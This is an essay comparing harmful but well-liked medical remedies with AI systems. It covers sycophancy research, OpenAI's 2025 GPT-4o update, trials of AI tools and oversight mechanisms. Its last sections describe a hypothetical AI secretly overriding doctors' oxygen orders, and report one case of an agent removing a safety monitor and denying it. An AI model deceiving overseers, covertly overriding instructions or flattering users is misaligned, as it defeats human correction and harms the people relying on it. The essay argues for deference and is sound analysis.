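In 1973 Kenneth Cross of the London Hospital Medical College used national death records to try to estimate how many babies had died because of oxygen restriction. In England and Wales, deaths between the first and sixth days after birth had fallen along a smooth curve for decades. Deaths on the day of birth had followed a similar curve until the early 1950s, then fell more slowly. Cross extended the earlier curve and found that actual deaths exceeded the projection by a little over 700 a year. Blindness from the eye disease had fallen from around 50 cases a year, so he calculated that each sighted baby "may have cost some 16 deaths".

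The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline. Suppose 5,000 babies die on their first day in one year. Fifteen years later, the annual number will be about 3,170 if it falls by 3 percent a year, and about 3,690 if it falls by 2 percent. Someone who expected the faster decline but saw the slower one would count more than 500 excess deaths in that year alone, even if the forecast was the only error.

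Other changes could also have affected the trend. Silverman points out that doctors began giving premature babies new drugs against infection at about the same time, and that some of these later proved dangerous. Oxygen had been plentiful in British hospitals only since about 1948, so restricting it should mostly have undone a few years of gains, unless nurseries gave less than they had before 1948.

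Bolton and Cross (1974), in *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia*, tested the idea against records from New York. As they had predicted, the decline stalled only among babies of low birth weight, and the effect was stronger in New York City than in the rest of the state. They also ruled out changes in stillbirths as an explanation, but drugs that were poisonous to premature babies could have produced the same pattern by weight. They estimated more than 20,000 unnecessary deaths in England and Wales since 1950 and more than 150,000 in the United States, though the American count begins several years before most nurseries there cut back on oxygen.

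Silverman thought the hypothesis impossible to prove, but later writers have been less careful. *NeOProM*, the plan for a large analysis of oxygen trials, states as fact that over 150,000 premature babies died from lack of oxygen in the 20 years after its use was restricted. The restriction very likely caused deaths, because the blood measurements show that some babies were getting too little oxygen, but neither the total nor the ratio of 16 to one deserves much confidence.

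### What later trials found

By the 1990s, nurseries could clip a sensor to a baby's hand or foot and continuously measure its oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen. Researchers could then compare target saturations instead of oxygen concentrations in the incubator. One trial randomly assigned 649 infants who already had moderately severe eye disease to a target of 89–94 percent or 96–99 percent. The higher target did not significantly slow the eye disease, and it caused more lung problems.

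In 2018, the NeOProM researchers published combined results from five trials of nearly 5,000 infants born before 28 weeks. About 19.9 percent of infants died with an oxygen saturation target of 85–89 percent, compared with 17.1 percent with a target of 91–95 percent. But 10.9 percent of the low-target group needed treatment for eye disease, compared with 14.9 percent of the high-target group. These results confirm that doctors face a trade-off between survival and eye disease. The trials can't be used to check Cross's ratio, because they compared two fairly similar targets and most infants treated for the eye disease today do not go blind. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* still describes the best range as unknown.

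Older nurses at Gallinger Municipal Hospital secretly turned the oxygen back on at night. They were wrong about what caused the blindness, but they had some reason to fear that babies would die without the oxygen.

### Telling sound warnings from false ones

A specific prediction helps if rival explanations do not predict the same thing. Lenz's accusation implied that a particular set of limb defects would disappear after thalidomide left the market, and it did. The Bendectin lawsuits blamed the drug for cleft lips, deafness, club feet and even hereditary conditions, and Brent notes that neither side's experts ever identified a characteristic pattern of injury. But a distinctive injury should not be required, because the babies harmed by oxygen restriction died of a common lung disease. Bolton and Cross's predictions were specific but could not separate the effects of oxygen from those of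 dangerous drugs.

Independent repetition counted heavily against the Bendectin claim. In 1979 Kenneth Rothman and colleagues found that mothers of children with heart defects were 1.8 times as likely as other mothers to have taken the drug. When Rothman and Sally Zierler looked again in 1985, the ratio was 1.09. By contrast, hardly anyone tried to repeat the Johns Hopkins finding on oxygen restriction, and the next widely noticed review of deaths came 14 years later.

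The best comparison groups also favored Bendectin. Studies that followed women through pregnancy covered more than 13,000 who took the drug and 120,000 who did not, while the early warnings came mostly from single cases. By the same standard, doctors in 1960 could have dismissed Avery and Oppenheimer's criticism of the 40 percent ceiling on oxygen, because their comparison group came from a different decade. But those doctors should also have applied that standard to the ceiling, which had no better support because no trial had tested it in babies' first two days of life.

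Openness would have exposed McBride's experiment much sooner, since anyone who compared the paper with Vardy's records could have seen the changes. According to Brent, none of the families' experts had published a study or review concluding that Bendectin caused birth defects in humans. Brent had testified for the company in four cases, and Steven Lamm, one of McKeigue's coauthors, is also listed as a defense witness. Their conclusions are still credible because others can check the published studies behind them, and because the FDA's advisers had reached the same view in 1980. The final report of the oxygen trial stated that 634 babies had died before they could enroll. Any reader could have seen that the trial left out these deaths, but few doctors looked until the harm had gone on for years.

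These tests would have made Bendectin look fairly safe by 1980. They would have left oxygen restriction uncertain in 1960, when the right response was to measure deaths in the first two days and let doctors give more oxygen to babies struggling to breathe. Both judgments benefit from hindsight, and two cases chosen because their outcomes are known cannot show how well the tests would work on a new warning.

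## Which AI uses are liked by users and developers yet do harm?

Users can like an AI system, and its developer can believe it helps, whether or not it does. To find out whether such a system is a harmful remedy, a study needs a control group and has to measure both what users thought of the system and what happened to them.

Many studies cannot show whether an AI use is both liked and harmful, because they either collect user ratings without measuring results or test an AI system's behavior without involving users. For example, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested 17 language models, the systems that produce a chatbot's answers. They asked each model whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again in a new conversation in which the user preferred the opposite answer. The models switched sides in 5 to 56 percent of cases,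 and more capable models tended to switch less. This switching is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users when that does not serve them. No users took part, so the results cannot show whether anyone followed such advice or was harmed by it.

### How approval becomes part of the product

Users' approval can change a chatbot, whereas the grateful customer letters that a patent-medicine company could print did not change its medicine. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes answers to many prompts, and the company scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

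The result of training depends on how much accuracy and approval each count. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If approval makes up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.66. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, so training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one.

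Developers also use approval to decide whether a new model is an improvement. In an A/B test, a small group of users tries the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one. If training has already favored answers that users rate highly, they will probably rate the new version highly too. The users and the developer then agree that the model is better, but their agreement is weak evidence because the developer relies largely on the users' ratings. The same problem arises when a doctor judges a remedy by how grateful patients are.

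### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers, and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

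Before release, automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, so it had to weigh good test results against a few experts' impressions. It released the model because users had liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

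By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. This was very fast by the standards of medicine, because flattery is easy to recognize in a written answer and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model and had an older version ready. In 1937, by contrast, FDA staff had to search people's medicine cabinets for Elixir Sulfanilamide.

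The episode shows that users' approval misled a developer, but it doesn't show that the update was a harmful remedy, because OpenAI's account describes what users thought and how the model behaved, not what happened to people who took the model's advice. User feedback also deserves some credit for the correction, since it was among the signals the company was watching that weekend.

### Advice that takes the user's side

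Experiments can measure what sycophantic advice does to people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case. Responses from eleven leading models contradicted that verdict 51 percent of the time, on average.

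The team then ran two randomized experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind and imagined themselves as the writer. Some read an AI reply that supported the writer, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

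On a seven-point scale, people who got sycophantic replies rated themselves more in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior, by about 1.5 and 0.5 points. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Yet people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 percent higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

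The replies probably caused these differences, but it is harder to say who was worse off. In the first experiment, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that the people who felt more in the right were mistaken. In the second, nobody heard the other side of the conflict. Both experiments also compared one AI with another. In the first, the other AI criticized the writer, so part of the gap may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. Right after the conversation, the researchers measured how willing people were to repair a relationship, but they did not check whether people later did so.

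Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). Their neutral AI presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic AI about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral AI. The earlier experiments used different measures, but these results suggest that some of the earlier effect came from the critical replies.

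In their three-week main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm because the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

People who used the sycophantic AI felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and more often intended to act on the advice. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the AI had no effect. If this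 is a harm, it is a common-event harm, and nobody could notice such a change in their own life and trace it to a chatbot.

Other results were more reassuring. The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group and felt about as well understood by them. The three kinds of AI did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. Social satisfaction was a planned but exploratory measure, so that finding needs repeating. The comparison with the neutral AI does not show whether the sycophantic group was worse off than people who used no AI.

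In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of AI, unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who tested all three and kept the most popular would have kept the sycophantic one. The experiment measured only preference, so it cannot show whether the choice harmed them.

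### Does a more accurate assistant get better results?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared users' approval with results on everyday tasks. They instructed one version of a model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no special instructions. All four scored 53 or 54 percent on a test of general knowledge, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept challenging their answers.

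| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Discussions that left people less confident | Average improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, and they were less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other. Another 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Their emails improved by similar amounts whichever version they used, and chance could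 explain the differences.

People liked the accurate version less, but Naveed and Fain did not detect harm from the agreeable versions. The accuracy scores came from automated tests, the approval ratings from the discussions, and the email scores from a different group of people, so the study cannot show that anyone preferred a version that gave them worse results. A short complaint may also be too easy a task to reveal a difference. And people may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its honesty, because the instructions affected both.

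The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, siding with the user's stated opinion on 72 to 80 percent of test questions, where 50 percent would be neutral. Making it more sycophantic did not significantly raise its ratings, so a developer seeking approval would have gained little from doing so.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest conflict between belief and outcome comes from a trial of AI programming tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one.

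The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent. Afterward they estimated that it had reduced it by 20 percent, but it had actually increased it by 19 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of nearly 40 percent.

The evidence against the programmers' belief came from working times they had recorded themselves. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the slowdown appeared only when the researchers compared the two sets of tasks.

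The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The participants also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to help with. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models. The trial measured how long the work took, so the programmers may still have found it easier or more pleasant.

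AI tools have improved greatly since then. METR (2026), the research organization that ran the first trial, started another in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including 10 from the original group. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Chance could explain either result, but METR believes the true savings are probably larger.

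The reason is selection bias. More programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Enthusiasm for vitamin E had similarly ended the comparison at Johns Hopkins, although the programmers' enthusiasm was probably better founded.

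In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they thought it had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect finished work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. AI probably speeds up experienced programmers now, but their own estimates of how much are unreliable.

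### AI in schools and universities

In Sierra Leone, an AI tutor that teachers liked also improved learning. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 students in total, either to continue with ordinary lessons or to use Google's AI tutor for about half of their lessons. Teachers planned the lessons with the tutor, and students worked in pairs. After eight weeks, the tutor had raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

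Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used the tutor. Teachers were largely positive, which matched the results, and said that students rushed to class to use it. However, students who started strong in mathematics gained more. Based on the trial's figures, a student who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06.

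An AI tutor seems to have harmed students' performance at a large public university in the United States. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomized trial there with 2,379 students and 30 instructors, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also participated much less in their courses' online activities, so the tutor may have displaced more useful study.

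These results concern grades and participation, not whether students thought the tutor was helping, so the trial is evidence that the tool was harmful but not that it was popular. The trial also does not show that AI tutors generally harm university students. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 students preparing for an exam. Students did better with unrestricted access than when they first had to read on their own.

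Two other experiments measured both opinion and learning. Gallegos gave some students guidance on using a course chatbot as a tutor, which raised their rating of the chatbot's usefulness by 0.38 standard deviations and their final exam results by 0.21. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes in a trial with 7,200 students. Scores rose on supervised, in-person exams, but students' course evaluations did not change, so a university relying on those evaluations would have missed the benefit.

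An AI sometimes affects other people more than it affects its user. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports on a randomized trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and the students of weaker teachers also scored lower on standardized final exams. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, adds that students found the classes less interesting and less enjoyable. A survey of teachers alone might have made the assistant look successful, much as a soothing syrup could seem to work to a parent who wanted a quiet night. Unlike infants given the syrup, though, the students could say that something was wrong.

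### Has anyone shown lasting harm?

None of these studies shows that an AI system liked by both users and developers did lasting harm. The lower grades at the American university come closest, because they stay on a student's record. But nobody has shown that those students still knew less a year later, or that they had approved of the tutor. The programmers in the first METR trial did believe in a tool that was slowing them down, but nothing suggests that the slowdown would have continued if they had stopped using AI.

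The evidence on sycophancy concerns short-term changes in attitude. Cheng and colleagues measured these changes after a single reply or conversation, and Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks. The evidence that AI can help is stronger, at least in education, where the trials in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities measured learning directly.

Three weeks is not long enough to rule out a slow injury like the brain tumors caused by scalp X-rays. If years of sycophantic advice weakened people's friendships, no trial so far could have detected it. A longer trial would need a comparison group willing to give up sycophantic AI for years, and METR has had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI on even half of their tasks.

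## Which of these checks would work for AI systems?

AI companies rely on human oversight: people watch what a system does and correct it when it goes wrong. Oversight works only if at least one overseer sees the error. If a system's users and its developer both believe the system helps, nobody who could correct it has a reason to.

Adding overseers does little good when they all judge from the same information. Suppose users fail to notice a harmful feature 20 percent of the time, and developers fail 10 percent of the time. If they judge independently, both will miss it in 2 percent of cases. But if developers judge mainly by users' ratings, they will miss almost everything the users miss, and the share missed by both will rise toward 20 percent. A useful check has to use information that does not depend on the shared belief.

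### Randomized comparisons

The A/B tests that developers already run resemble randomized trials, but they usually measure ratings and usage, which are surrogate outcomes. A trial designed to find harm would have to count events such as hospital admissions or failed courses.

Imagine that 1.0 percent of adults have a certain serious mental health crisis each year, and that using an AI companion raises the figure to 1.2 percent. Among 10 million users, that is 20,000 extra crises a year. But this would be a common-event harm, because ten of every twelve users who had a crisis would have had one anyway. The number of people a trial would need in each group is approximately

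*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 reflects the usual standards, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.010 and 0.012, the answer is roughly 43,000 people in each group. Investigators would expect about 430 crises in one group and 516 in the other. The whole trial would be about twelve times the size of the one that tested AI teaching tools at 19 universities.

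A large developer could easily find that many people, since the trial would need fewer than one in 5,000 of those who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. It would be harder to learn what happened to them, because the developer has their conversations while hospitals, insurers and schools have the records of outcomes. Linking these records would require consent and strict privacy protection. At present, developers publish little even about how people use their products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, cites a 2024 transparency index in which developers scored an average of 15 percent for information about their models' effects after release, their lowest score in any area.

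Developers also replace their models quickly, so the version in a year-long trial might be off the market before the results arrived. One solution is to test a design choice that outlasts any single version, such as how readily the system agrees with its users. Researchers would randomly assign some users to a less agreeable setting and keep them on it through each update. The result would still be useful when the next model came out, although the size of the effect might change.

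People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. If half the control group used a similar companion on their own, the group's rate would rise to 1.1 percent. The gap between the groups would halve, and the trial would need nearly 180,000 people in each group. Comparing two versions of a product avoids this problem. But like the study that compared two kinds of lobotomy, it can show only which version is safer, not whether either one helps.

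### Incident reports

Investigators choose a trial's outcomes in advance, so they can miss an injury that nobody thought of. In medicine, adverse event reports help fill this gap. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for AI. People could report a bad experience with a particular system, and an administrator would pool the reports and act when a pattern emerged. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use. Existing databases mostly collect news stories about AI in general, which reveal little about how one product behaves.

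Dai and colleagues think luck played a part in the quick correction of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Users posted examples of the chatbot encouraging people to stop their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. Many were funny or shocking enough to spread, so Twitter in effect pooled the complaints. At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to have developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues say that OpenAI took no comparably decisive action on these. They concede that the problem was harder, because restoring an older model would not have solved it, but they suspect that the Reddit posts had less effect because each one read as a personal story.

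Collecting reports is not enough if nobody looks for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from studying the complaints as a group. The American vaccine reporting system, by contrast, exists to find patterns. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the pooled reports later suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men.

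Bommasani and colleagues recommend a government system that requires developers to report incidents and allows users to do so. They say this could reveal harms that regulators had not thought to list. Yet they want the system to begin with a narrow set of harms, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones. The agency could widen the list later, but it may never receive the reports that would justify adding a harm that is not listed. They also suggest that developers who test a model sufficiently before release, and publish a summary, could skip some mandatory reporting. That exemption would be a mistake for errors that users and developers share. OpenAI's flattering update did well in most of its tests before release, which made reports from the public more important.

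Developers can also report problems in their own models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior the company had seen in its models over the previous six months. Outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of learning about some of them. But the company decides what to investigate and disclose, and a model that behaves as its developer intended may never appear in such a report, even if it harms its users.

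Hospitals could review failures in more depth. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) adapt the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. In one of their examples, an AI system handles a refill of methotrexate, which some patients must take weekly because daily doses can be dangerous. The record is incomplete, a pill bottle from elsewhere is labelled "daily", and the system accepts the daily dose. Reviewers would preserve the system's input and output, work out how the error got through, and assign someone to fix the cause, perhaps by adding an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug.

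Mui and colleagues tried their classification on five illustrative cases, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 judgments. This is weak evidence that reviewers at other hospitals would agree as often, because the two reviewers' initials match those of two authors. A review begins only after someone has identified an error or a near miss, so if the doctor and the system both follow a mistaken guideline, nobody starts one. The method also excludes patients who consult a chatbot on their own.

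Reports would probably miss the invented rise in mental health crises, because people would have to suspect the AI companion before reporting it. They would also miss bad advice that pleased the user. Accepting reports from people close to the user would help with some of these cases, since a worried partner may not share the user's good opinion of the chatbot. Dai and colleagues, for example, would accept a report from someone whose partner a chatbot had been calling a "chosen one".

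Even a clear pattern may not lead to action. Mozilla, a nonprofit, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. Dai and colleagues add that outside groups often run out of money for such projects, and that organized campaigns can flood a reporting system with misleading complaints.

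### Staged release

A developer or regulator can limit the damage from an unknown harm by letting only a few people use a system at first. Utah began a test of this kind in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterward, and from then on physicians check a weekly sample.

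This is a sensible place to start, since patients can stop using a cream that irritates their skin. But the early stages are too small to reveal uncommon harms.

| True rate of a harm | Chance of at least one case in 100 patients | Chance of at least one case in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If none of the first 500 patients had a certain reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 170. The table also assumes that someone would recognize the harm as soon as it happened and connect it with the prescription.

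The physicians can catch prescriptions that a good doctor would not write, which are probably the most likely kind of error, but they cannot catch mistakes that good doctors also make. A physician reviewing ringworm treatments in 1909 would have approved the X-rays, and the tumors would have appeared long after the last stage of any pilot. To detect a shared error, each stage would have to measure what happened to patients, include a comparison group and last long enough for the harm to appear. Regulators could do part of this by choosing at random which clinics get the system first and comparing them with the clinics still waiting.

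*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each increase in an AI system's independence to its results. The design is for hospital AI that arranges care, for example by sending a patient's records to a nursing home. A separate layer of fixed rules checks each action in advance and approves it, sends it back for revision, blocks it or refers it to a person. The AI earns more independence on one type of task at a time and automatically loses it if its record worsens. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated parts of the design on past hospital records and do not claim that it benefits patients. Because the design would enforce the hospital's existing policies, it could reveal that a policy was harmful only if the results it tracked included patients' health.

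### Outside scrutiny

Independent evaluators have less reason than a developer to think well of a product. Bommasani and colleagues argue that they are also far more numerous than a company's own testers and have more varied backgrounds. But many companies' terms of service forbid this research, so someone who exposes a flaw can lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for independent testing in a joint letter.

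Outsiders can still share the mistaken belief, as outside experts did before the first METR trial of AI programming tools. Measuring how long the work took corrected their mistake. Evaluators who only question a model and never track how its users fare will have the same difficulty as the developer.

Employees may notice a problem before any outsider can. According to Bommasani and colleagues, whistleblower laws often protect only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no protection, because the breach may be legal. Whistleblower protection helps even less with sincere errors, since the company may have broken neither the law nor its policy. The OpenAI staff who felt that the 2025 update was "slightly off" had no misconduct to report. They needed managers who would delay a release when experienced people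 objected, even vaguely, and a test that could show whether the objection was right.

A government agency can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) says the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, much as it used its power over advertising against Radithor.

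Such an inquiry could uncover the kind of secret that Grünenthal kept about thalidomide and nerve damage. It is less suited to finding an error that the company itself believes, because a company that never measured what happened to its users has no record of the harm for investigators to find. An agency could still help by asking for such measurements and reporting publicly when there are none.

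### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Widukind Lenz could learn a great deal by asking mothers whether they had taken thalidomide, because the drug had one composition and a few common uses. Asking patients whether they had used a chatbot would reveal much less. Many would say yes, and the important differences would be in what the chatbot had told them. Chatbots also change every few months, and the same one may draft a contract for one person and discuss a divorce with another.

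Tracing exposure and withdrawing a harmful product can be easier with AI than with drugs. Mothers forgot taking thalidomide, but an AI developer may have an exact record of each conversation. It can also withdraw a bad version from every user within about a day, as OpenAI did. Neither advantage applies to models that people download and run themselves. Bommasani and colleagues note that the developers of such models may be unable to track their effects, and nobody can recall the copies.

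An AI system can also affect the judgment of the people who are supposed to evaluate it. Unlike radium water, a chatbot can reassure a user who has begun to worry about it. A user who asks whether the conversations are helping may get a persuasive answer that is not independent evidence. Parents who relied on facilitated communication had a similar problem when they took the typed messages as proof that the method worked.

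But an AI system, unlike a drug, might also notice the error. If it has read the relevant research, it could tell its users and its developer that they are wrong.

### What should an AI do if it thinks everyone is wrong?

Imagine an AI system that drafts the daily care orders in a nursery for premature babies in 1951. It concludes from the published cases that oxygen is blinding the babies. The doctors, the nurses and the system's developer all believe that oxygen protects the babies' brains. The system could state its objection and then follow instructions, openly decline to draft the oxygen orders, or secretly write lower concentrations than the doctors asked for.

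OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents reject the secret override. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, but must remain "faithful to human intent and oversight". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the nursery, which criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out consequences that a person may have overlooked and help the person reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made. The same approach applies to instructions from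 developers and from OpenAI.

Mowshowitz says the model must also support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and flag any disagreement with their decisions. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for hard cases.

Anthropic explicitly allows its model, Claude, to refuse tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage that asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must be open about not helping and must not secretly do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct the model.

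OpenAI is more wary of letting a model refuse because of its own view of the general good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for all their users. The Spec sets firm limits to protect people, but within them models should follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result.

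### The case for deference

An AI system can be right most of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with everyone. Suppose users and developers share 1,000 beliefs about what helps, and 20 of them are false. A model objects to 18 of the 20 and to 49 of the 980 true beliefs, so it judges about 95 percent of the beliefs correctly. But only 18 of its 67 objections are correct, so if it acted on all of them, it would do the wrong thing nearly three times out of four. If it told people its objections instead, they could investigate the 67 beliefs and might correct 18 errors they would otherwise have missed.

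These numbers are invented, and a better model or a worse set of human beliefs would change the result. But Anthropic warns that a model may have harmful values that are hard to notice, or too little information about itself, the world or its situation. Both are reasons to expect some mistaken objections. The nursery system, for example, would have information from the journals but could not examine a baby.

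The nurses at Gallinger Municipal Hospital who overrode the trial by secretly turning on the oxygen at night may have harmed the babies they meant to protect, and they blurred the trial's comparison. An AI system that secretly lowered the oxygen would have had a better theory, but it would have spoiled the evidence in the same way. If it had lowered the oxygen too far, as hospitals did a few years later, babies would have died without the doctors knowing why.

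Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. When one doctor wrongly abandons a treatment, other doctors' patients still receive it and provide a comparison. If the same AI system ran a thousand nurseries, a mistaken override would change the treatment in all of them at once. For the same reason, identical objections from a thousand copies would not be a thousand independent opinions.

Overseers also cannot easily tell a well-meant override from a dangerous malfunction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A company that tolerated well-intentioned deception would have to judge a model's intentions from the model's own account, even though the model was willing to deceive it.

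### The case against silent compliance

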